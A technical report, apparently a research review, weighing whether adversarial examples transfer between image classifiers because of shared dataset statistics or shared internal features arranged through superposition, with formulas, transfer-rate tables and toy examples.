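# Shared internal features or shared dataset statistics as the explanation of adversarial transfer

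## Adversarial transfer and two ways to explain it

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately computed perturbation so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, labels correctly. When a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added to the photograph, GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

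Such images often fool other networks too, including those with a different architecture and those trained on a separately drawn sample of images. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can use it to fool a model without having access to it. Transfer is puzzling because the two networks start from different random weights and end with different weights, yet the same image fools both. One explanation is that both networks learned to compute the same things internally. Another is that both exploit the same patterns in their training data, whether or not their internal computations match.

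### How an attack finds the perturbation

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output fits the correct label badly. An attack leaves the weights as they are and adjusts the image instead, to increase the loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update rule, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is

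$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{(t)}$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The starting point $x^{(0)}$ is either the original or a random point close to it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel value moves. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ is the fast gradient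 sign method (FGSM), the method used in the gibbon example.

A budget is meaningful only with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The rule above uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. The other common choice is the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

As written, the rule is for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance, substitutes it for $y$, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that class.

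Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The final loss values clustered tightly, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. A network therefore has many nearly unrelated weaknesses around a single image, and nothing in the update rule steers PGD towards one that another network shares.

### Measuring transfer

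The attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model. Security writers call these the surrogate and the victim. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations that also fool the target model. In targeted transfer, the target model must also give the same wrong class that the attacker chose for the source model.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks under the same conditions. It used 1,000 photographs in the format of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, which means that no pixel value could change by more than 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The source model in the results below is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. VGG-16 is also convolutional,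 while ViT, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Plain iteration, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | – | – |
| L2T | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 19.7% | 13.0% |

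Plain iteration is the PGD rule without a random start. It nearly always fools the source model, ResNet-50, but transfers worse than a single step because the repeated steps overfit the perturbation to that model. L2T and OPS reduce this overfitting by computing gradients under many transformations, which raises the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT from 7.5% to 90.6%. The transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the two models, so a low rate under plain PGD is poor evidence that two networks have little in common.

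The targeted columns, for which the attacks ran 300 steps, deserve more weight in an argument about causes. If ResNet-50 classifies the panda as a gibbon and ViT classifies it as a bear, the perturbation counts as an untargeted success, but the noise may only have obscured the evidence for "panda". With a thousand classes, a target model will rarely output the attacker's chosen class by chance. Since it does so in 41.5% of cases, something about the direction of the perturbation must have the same effect on both networks.

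### Two meanings of "feature"

The explanation of adversarial transfer depends partly on what "feature" means. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function from the input to a real number, and studies the functions that correlate with the label. The average blueness of the top third of a photograph is a feature in this sense. If it is higher for aeroplanes than for frogs, it predicts the label, and would do so even if nobody had ever built a neural network. This report calls such a regularity a predictive statistic. The paper focuses on non-robust features, which are predictive statistics whose correlation with the label a small perturbation can reverse.

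Researchers who study the insides of networks usually use "feature" differently, to mean an internal feature, which is a variable that a network computes and then uses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies features with directions in a layer's activation space, that is, with weighted combinations of the layer's neurons. Its clearest example is a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. These units respond to curved edges at particular orientations and feed later units for circles and spirals. Part of the evidence for an internal feature comes from intervention. If a researcher alters the activation along the feature's direction and the network's output changes accordingly, the network was using the feature.

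The two meanings are easy to confuse, since every internal feature is also a function of the input. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which is almost the definition Ilyas and colleagues use. Partway through their paper, they move towards the internal meaning by equating the features a deep network uses with the activations of its second-to-last layer. Their explanation of transfer, that any two models are "likely to learn similar non-robust features", fits either meaning.

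The overlap goes only one way, though. Many functions of an image predict its label without any network computing them. Information can also be present in a network's activations without affecting its decisions. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed images of coloured, textured shapes to an untrained AlexNet (an early convolutional network). A linear classifier could read the object's colour perfectly from the network's last convolutional layer, even though the network was not using colour for anything.

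With the meanings apart, each explanation of transfer takes one sentence.

- **The data-statistics account:** perturbations transfer because the outputs of both models depend on the same predictive statistics of the data.
- **The shared-features account:** perturbations transfer because both models compute the same, or similarly arranged, internal features.

The data-statistics account comes mainly from Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) develops the shared-features account most fully, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents an earlier version. Both papers build on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

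### Available and exploited statistics

In the data-statistics account, models must depend on a statistic, and its presence in the training data doesn't guarantee that. A learner could predict labels from a statistic that a given model doesn't use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a small example, a training set of stars and moons in which an object's position predicted its class as well as its shape did. The images therefore did not indicate that shape was the intended cue. A three-layer network learned position and failed when the objects appeared elsewhere.

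Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned this into a controlled test. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, and the network trains only on the three in which colour and shape go together, so that every red object is a square with label 1, every green one is an ellipse with label 2, and so on. A network can fit this training data perfectly by following colour alone or shape alone, but it cannot follow both on the other six combinations, where the cues conflict. Testing it on those six shows which cue it follows. Over all nine, a network that follows colour scores 100% against labels assigned by colour, but three out of nine, or 33.3%, against labels assigned by shape, because the two labellings agree only on the training combinations.

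Suppose that networks A and B have the same training data and accuracy, but A classifies images by colour and B by shape. An attacker who runs PGD on A will shift the colours of an image towards those of another class. B ignores colour, so the perturbation does not transfer. Training on the same data is therefore not enough for transfer, because both models must also exploit the same statistic. Anyone who explains transfer by dataset statistics must either assume that both models do this or explain why they do.

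The reason would have to come from inductive bias, meaning the preferences that a learner's architecture, objective and training method give it among solutions that fit the data equally well. Scimeca and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind. When colour, shape, scale and orientation were equally predictive, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored near 100% on colour and at chance on the rest, with little variation over ten random initialisations. A 20-layer ResNet also favoured colour, though less completely. The researchers had to add the mismatched combinations of cues to the training set to get networks that followed one of the neglected cues. Hermann and Lampinen found the same preference for colour inside the network. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was far easier to decode from the trained AlexNet, and in some layers shape had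 become harder to decode than before training.

So A and B would be an unlikely pair if both came from ordinary training on those coloured squares. It is less clear that the same holds for photographs. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on ImageNet that had to categorise new objects from a single example. Networks that differed only in their random seed varied greatly in how strongly they relied on shape over colour, though their accuracy was nearly equal. The experiments in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also suggest that natural images contain many more than two usable cues, so two networks could more easily rely on overlapping but different sets.

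### What the answer would mean for universality

The choice between the two explanations bears on a wider hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues called universality. They proposed that separately trained networks, even ones trained for different tasks, converge on the same internal features and connect them in similar ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists universality as one of the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to identify features in each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to work out each network's features and connections separately.

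Direct evidence of shared features is laborious to collect. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four architectures but called their evidence anecdotal. They also noted that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same pictures, and so correlate highly despite being different features. Later work has measured the overlap between models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports an average universality score of 0.196 for 162 trained vision models, with a wide spread, compared with about 0.03 for random noise or raw pixels. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a few hundred features shared by two large vision models were enough to produce 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that shared representations exist but argues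 that systematic differences between perceptual systems rule out strong universality.

Adversarial transfer would be a useful addition to the evidence for universality, because researchers can measure it without looking inside either network. If perturbations transfer because both networks compute the same internal features, then every high transfer rate supports universality, and thousands of rates have already been published. If perturbations transfer only because both networks exploit the same dataset statistics, the rates show that the networks respond alike to certain input patterns, but not how each network computes its response.

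That second possibility is plausible, since models can behave similarly while using different internal mechanisms. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models of several families compare numbers. In the Qwen models, a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, produced the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components, although the models behaved similarly on the task. A transfer rate also measures behaviour, so it can support universality only with a further argument that the shared response comes from shared features.

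## The case for shared dataset statistics

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple linear models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which earlier explanations had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks or to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training sample). A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the total rises by about 10.5, although no single value changes visibly. In one of their tests, perturbing images of handwritten 3s and 7s raised a linear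 classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

This arithmetic explains how faint changes add up. But a perturbation transfers only if pushing the values in the same directions misleads both models. Ilyas and colleagues traced this shared sensitivity to the data. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so training does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well. If the texture also predicts the class on new images, separately trained classifiers will tend to use it, and a perturbation that reverses it will fool them all.

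Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later contrasted two possible worlds in *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange with critics. In World 1, a network is sensitive to directions that don't help classify natural images, so adversarial examples are bugs that better training might remove. In World 2, the network is sensitive to directions that help it classify correctly, so removing the sensitivity also removes useful information. The data-statistics account of transfer depends on World 2.

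### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They scale each feature $f$, in their broad sense of any numerical function of the input, to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label strongly enough for their product to average at least $\rho$, a positive number, over the data ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for this average):

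$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The infimum means that the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation for each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ bounded away from zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

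A classifier in this framework predicts the label from a weighted sum of features, $\operatorname{sgn}\big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\big)$. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends on how well this prediction matches the label. That loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, so the classifier uses any useful feature. Adversarial training computes the loss after attacking each training input, so it penalises reliance on non-robust features.

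### A model with two Gaussian classes

The same paper works out the consequences exactly for data from two Gaussian distributions, one per class, with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is $\operatorname{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. When the coordinates vary independently, it weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose the class means are $\pm(1,\ 0.1)$ and the variances are $(1,\ 0.0025)$. The second coordinate differs little between the classes, but it varies even less within each class, so it is the better predictor. The table shows the effect of letting an attacker shift a coordinate by 0.2.

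| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using it alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after a shift of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.89 |

By the definitions above, the first coordinate is a robust feature, and the second is a useful, non-robust one. The optimal weights are $1/1 = 1$ and $0.1/0.0025 = 40$. A point at the positive mean scores $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$, so the classifier labels it correctly. Lowering its second coordinate by 0.2 changes the score to $1 - 4 = -3$, which flips the label. The same shift in the first coordinate would lower the score only to 4.8. Over the whole distribution, the attack on the second coordinate cuts accuracy from 98.7% to 9.0%.

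Ilyas and colleagues describe this weakness as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Under the attacker's budget, a shift of 0.2 is small in every direction. Measured against the spread of the data, however, it is 0.2 standard deviations in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The altered point $(1, -0.1)$ is about 400 times as likely under the negative class as under the positive one, so "negative" is the right answer for it. Only an observer who ignores the second coordinate would call that answer a mistake.

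Adversarial training gives up some of this accuracy in exchange for robustness. The paper proves that this training leaves the learned means unchanged but enlarges the learned variances, especially the small ones. For an attacker whose changes have a typical length of 0.2, the formula for the enlarged variances gives weights of about 0.9 and 1.7. The resulting classifier is about 88% accurate on ordinary points, and still about 79% accurate when the attacker shifts the second coordinate by 0.2, down for positive points and up for negative ones.

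### From one model to many

Suppose two learners each draw their own sample from this distribution. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 flips the label of the positive mean for every linear rule through the origin whose second weight is more than 10 times its first. The optimal ratio is 40, and a sample of 100 points is typically enough to estimate it to within about 25%, so both learners will almost certainly be vulnerable to the same change. One might estimate the means and variances directly, and the other might be a deep network that reaches a similar score through many intermediate quantities. The change transfers because both learners approximate the same optimal rule, regardless of how they work internally.

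Adding a third coordinate to the model shows how a bug would differ. This coordinate has mean zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.001, so it carries no information about the label. A learner with 100 examples will misestimate its mean by about 0.0001. Dividing by the tiny variance turns that error into a weight of about 100 with a random sign. This weight hardly affects ordinary points, but an attacker can use it to move the score by about 20. A second learner with a different sample has an even chance of getting the opposite sign, in which case the attack would push its score in the wrong direction for the attacker. With a million examples, the accidental weight shrinks to about 1, while the weight of 40 on the second coordinate remains. Unlike World 2 vulnerabilities, World 1 vulnerabilities can therefore fade with more data and transfer unreliably.

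Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a related result for linear classifiers in general. If two linear classifiers are trained on independent samples from the same distribution, and each is correct and confident on most of its own training set, then with high probability a single direction is adversarial for both on a large share of both training sets. The theorem makes no assumption about the training method beyond independence and a limit on the size of the weights.

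The theorem's support for this explanation is limited, however. It counts a direction as adversarial if moving along it eventually changes the label, no matter how far that is. It also guarantees only that a shared direction exists, not that an attack on one classifier will find it. Charles and colleagues give an example of two accurate linear classifiers whose most natural adversarial directions do not transfer. Suppose, for instance, that one class lies around $(1, 1)$ and the other around $(-1, -1)$. A rule that uses only the first coordinate and a rule that uses only the second are both accurate. Lowering the first coordinate fools only the first rule, and fooling both requires changing both coordinates. The two rules are like a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape.

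No formula is known for the optimal classifier of photographs, so the argument for World 2 there rests on experiments. In the main experiment, a network was trained on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had targeted, and it did well on ordinary images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result also holds for medical images, with accuracy well above chance on all five collections tested.

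### Limits the authors set

Engstrom and colleagues say they did not intend to claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the dataset.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) had prompted the first clarification by producing bugs on purpose. He attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, while requiring that ten similar networks keep giving the correct label. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. They pushed a newly trained network into the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these were bugs and took their failure to transfer as further evidence that transfer comes from useful features. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a perturbation chosen to leave ten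 networks unaffected will probably leave an eleventh unaffected too, whether the networks share statistics or internal features.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the only vulnerability is a bug. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell black images from white ones even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. When a ResNet was trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for a single pass through the data, before memorising began, was robust.

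In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common bugs are under ordinary attacks. They trained four more networks from different random starting weights and measured how much each successful perturbation changed these networks' average output, relative to the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the perturbations at a budget of 3/255 produced less than a tenth of that difference, so they were largely specific to the attacked network. At a budget of 8/255, the share was only 0.2%.

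Crawford and colleagues use transfer to other networks to identify which perturbations use data features, so these percentages can't also be evidence for why perturbations transfer. A second test avoids most of this circularity because it involves only the attacked network. The researchers applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. After these changes, 95.1% of the images made with ordinary PGD kept the wrong label, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Whatever ordinary PGD exploits survives the same everyday changes as the content of a real photograph, as one would expect of a regularity in the data.

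The second clarification bears more directly on transfer. Engstrom and colleagues write that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that not every model learns, and that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of them. They attribute adversarial vulnerability partly to the dataset because ordinary training produced a more robust network when only the training images were changed.

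The explanation of transfer therefore still relies on inductive bias to make different models use the same features. The Gaussian model needs very little inductive bias for this, because there is one best rule and any competent learner approaches it. With photographs, there is no guarantee that different learners will approach the same rule.

### Objections to the definition

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous". He argues that every distribution has non-robust features by this definition, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

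A one-dimensional case shows how to build the twin. Let $x$ always lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for the positive class, and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the negative class. The feature $f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)$ predicts the label perfectly, and a shift of 0.11 cannot change that. Define $f'$ to equal $f$ inside those two intervals and $-f$ everywhere else. On the data, $f'$ is as useful as $f$. Yet no data point is more than 0.1 from the edge of its interval, so an attacker who can shift $x$ by 0.11 can always move it outside and reverse $f'$. Similarly, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a classifier can be right on all the data and still have adversarial examples if the data do not fill the input space. Natural photographs occupy very little of the space of possible pixel arrays, so many features can match on photographs and differ elsewhere.

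The objection matters for transfer because a dataset gives no basis for choosing between $f$ and $f'$, or between twins that reverse in different places. Two networks could agree on every natural photograph and still respond differently to every perturbed one. This problem is not visible in the Gaussian model, because its clouds extend over the whole plane, so almost every perturbed point has a more likely class.

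Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a different gap. He considered linear features, $f(x) = a^\top x / \lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$, where $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ scales the feature to variance one. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

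The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the most that an attacker can subtract from it, where $\lVert a \rVert_*$ measures how strongly the feature responds to the worst perturbation of length one. A feature is therefore useful and non-robust when the first term is clearly positive and the second is at least as large.

Goh met that condition in two ways. First, he combined many fragile features, each nearly useless alone, into a useful one, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Second, he mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the extended Gaussian example, an equal mixture of the standardised first and third coordinates has a usefulness of 0.5, and a shift of 0.2 in the third coordinate lowers its usefulness to about −141. The mixture counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about the label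 comes from the robust part and nearly all its fragility comes from the useless part.

Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition admits such contaminated features, but replied that their experiments rule them out. In one version of the relabelled-data experiment, they pushed every image towards the next class in a fixed order and gave it that class as its label. If the attack had worked only on contaminated features, it would have reversed the useless part of each mixture and left the useful part indicating the original class. A new network trained on these images would then have learned to associate evidence of each class with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images, but the actual networks classified them with accuracy well above chance.

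The reply shows that contamination is not the complete explanation, since a network that learned only from contaminated features could not have done so well. Some of the fragile features a network uses may still be contaminated, because the result requires only that some are not. The reply also doesn't fix the definition, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves say that their experiments support a finer claim than their formal definitions can express.

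The reply also does not extend to Nakkiran's twins. If the first network computes a twin, the attack moves images into the region where the twin reverses. A second network that learns the same twin from those images will classify ordinary photographs correctly, because the twin agrees with the robust feature on them. The experiment can therefore succeed with twins, as long as both networks respond alike to images that never occur in the original dataset, and ordinary photographs and their labels do not determine those responses.

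One remedy is to consider only the functions that a particular kind of model can readily learn. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe research that does this with kernels, functions that measure how similarly a given architecture treats two inputs. Each kernel yields a definite list of feature functions, and for several common architectures these fell into robust and non-robust groups. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) offers another remedy. It treats a feature as a number that an attacker can shift by a limited amount, and calls it non-robust if such shifts can make its distributions in the two classes nearly coincide. In the Gaussian example, a shift of 0.1 in each class is enough to do this for the second coordinate, while the first needs a shift of 1. This approach rules out an arbitrary twin only because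 the list of features is fixed in advance.

Both remedies need a list of candidate features, which the data distribution does not supply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses the units of the network's representation layer, just before the final classification, as its candidates and applies the formulas of Ilyas and colleagues to them. It calls a feature "a property of a classifier". Crawford and colleagues start from the opposite view, that the relevant features belong to the data, but conclude from their experiments that features also depend on how a model processes the input, so a dataset does not uniquely determine them.

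## The case for shared internal features

A dataset may not determine which features a network uses, so the shared-features account explains transfer by how networks represent features internally. It starts from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition makes each feature sensitive to many small input changes that are unrelated to it. Two networks that arrange their features similarly will be sensitive to the same changes, so a perturbation that fools one will fool the other.

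### Superposition and interference

A layer of two neurons has a two-dimensional activation space, so it can have only two directions at right angles to each other. To represent a third feature, the layer must let some directions overlap, and then activating one feature partly activates another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this unwanted activation "interference".

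Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and let $a_i$ be the strength of its activation. The layer's activation is then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is the interference. Each overlap $v_j^\top v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular, 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

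Interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. A photograph rarely contains a dog's snout, a church window and a bicycle wheel together, so most terms of the sum are zero. The network can also remove weak interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading and passing the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

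Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compressed $n$ artificial features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tried to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept the $m$ most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions.

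### How small changes add up

Before the ReLU, the network's estimate of the first feature is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights are the first row of $W^\top W$. Without superposition, this row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, it looks more like $(1, c, -c, c, \dots)$ for some small number $c$. The $\pm c$ entries come only from overlap between the feature directions. They do little harm on ordinary inputs, where most of the other features are zero, but an attacker can raise every input with a positive entry and lower every input with a negative one.

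If a layer packs 100 features into 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between features is at least about 0.2. If every overlap has that size, an attacker whose perturbation has a total length of 0.1 can change the first feature by 0.22, compared with 0.1 without superposition. About four fifths of this change comes from the 99 unrelated inputs, none of which changes by more than 0.009. The amplification is greater when the limit applies to each input separately. Shifting every input by 0.01 changes the feature by about 0.21, which is 21 times as much as shifting only its own input.

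Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for linear classifiers, but the weights here have a different origin. Unlike the large weight in the Gaussian example, the entries $\pm c$ carry no information about what they help to estimate. The accidental weight in that example would not persist with unlimited data, but these entries may, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because superposition is the best solution when features are sparse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole network rather than its behaviour on one example.

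Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but they suggested how it might explain transfer. If correlations between features strongly influence how those features are arranged, networks trained on similar data will have similar interference.

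They had already seen that correlations between features affected their arrangement. Features that occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room, neighbouring directions if there was less, and a single merged direction if there was hardly any. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposing directions, so that each suppressed the other.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

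Three years later, Gorton and Lewis followed up on the link to robustness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying the features' sparsity to control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs of opposite directions. When they repeated the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

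They then tested the effect in the reverse direction by adversarially training the small networks. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average interference was about twice as strong without adversarial training as with it.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so they measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that denser superposition would make the activations harder to reconstruct this way. The autoencoders did reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately, for a given number of active directions. In the last stage of the network, PGD images also activated an average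 of 351 dictionary directions, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it makes ResNet18 vulnerable. They showed only that adversarial training changes a quantity that probably reflects superposition. They also did not test whether attacks made on one network work on another.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but counted effective features by how evenly the dictionary directions share the total activation. Ten equally active directions count as ten, and the count falls toward one as a single direction comes to dominate. When they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold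 in the deep ones. Across a range of networks, adversarial training tended to raise the count for easy tasks and wide networks, and to lower it for hard tasks and narrow networks.

The two results may be compatible, because Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which is a harder task than CIFAR-10 because it has a thousand classes instead of ten. Still, if a network can become more robust while representing more features, robustness must depend on more than the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found that their adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, and they conjectured that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

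### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues' account centers on how features are arranged. They designed a task in which the correct class is still known after an attack. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. Each number is evidence for its block's class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total.

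Their networks apply two linear steps, $h = W_e x$ and $z = W_d h$, where $z$ has one score per class. The middle layer $h$ has fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces the classes into superposition, but the networks still exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer while leaving the same block with the largest total. Unlike the attack in the Gaussian example, every successful attack here causes a genuine error.

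The best attack has a simple formula. Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the rows of $W_d$ that give the scores of the correct class $s$ and a wrong class $t$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap $z_t - z_s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

For a perturbation of fixed length, this product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

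The change to input $i$ is therefore proportional to $v_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$, where $v_i$ is input $i$'s column of $W_e$. In the trained networks, all the inputs for a class had nearly the same column, and that column nearly matched the row that computes the class's score. Each class therefore has roughly one direction, and the overlaps between these directions determine how the attacker should change every input.

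A small made-up example shows how the arrangement of feature directions affects transfer. Networks P and R each have three classes, one input per class and a two-dimensional hidden layer. Both use the direction $(1, 0)$ for class 1 and $(0, 1)$ for class 2. For class 3, P uses $(0.71, -0.71)$, which points partly towards class 1, while R uses $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which points partly towards class 2. An attacker changes the input $(0.3, 0.5, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. Both inputs belong to class 2.

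| | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Class 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, before the attack | 0.30 | **0.50** | −0.14 |
| P, after the attack | **0.44** | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| R, before the attack | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.14 |
| R, after the attack | 0.16 | **0.64** | 0.34 |

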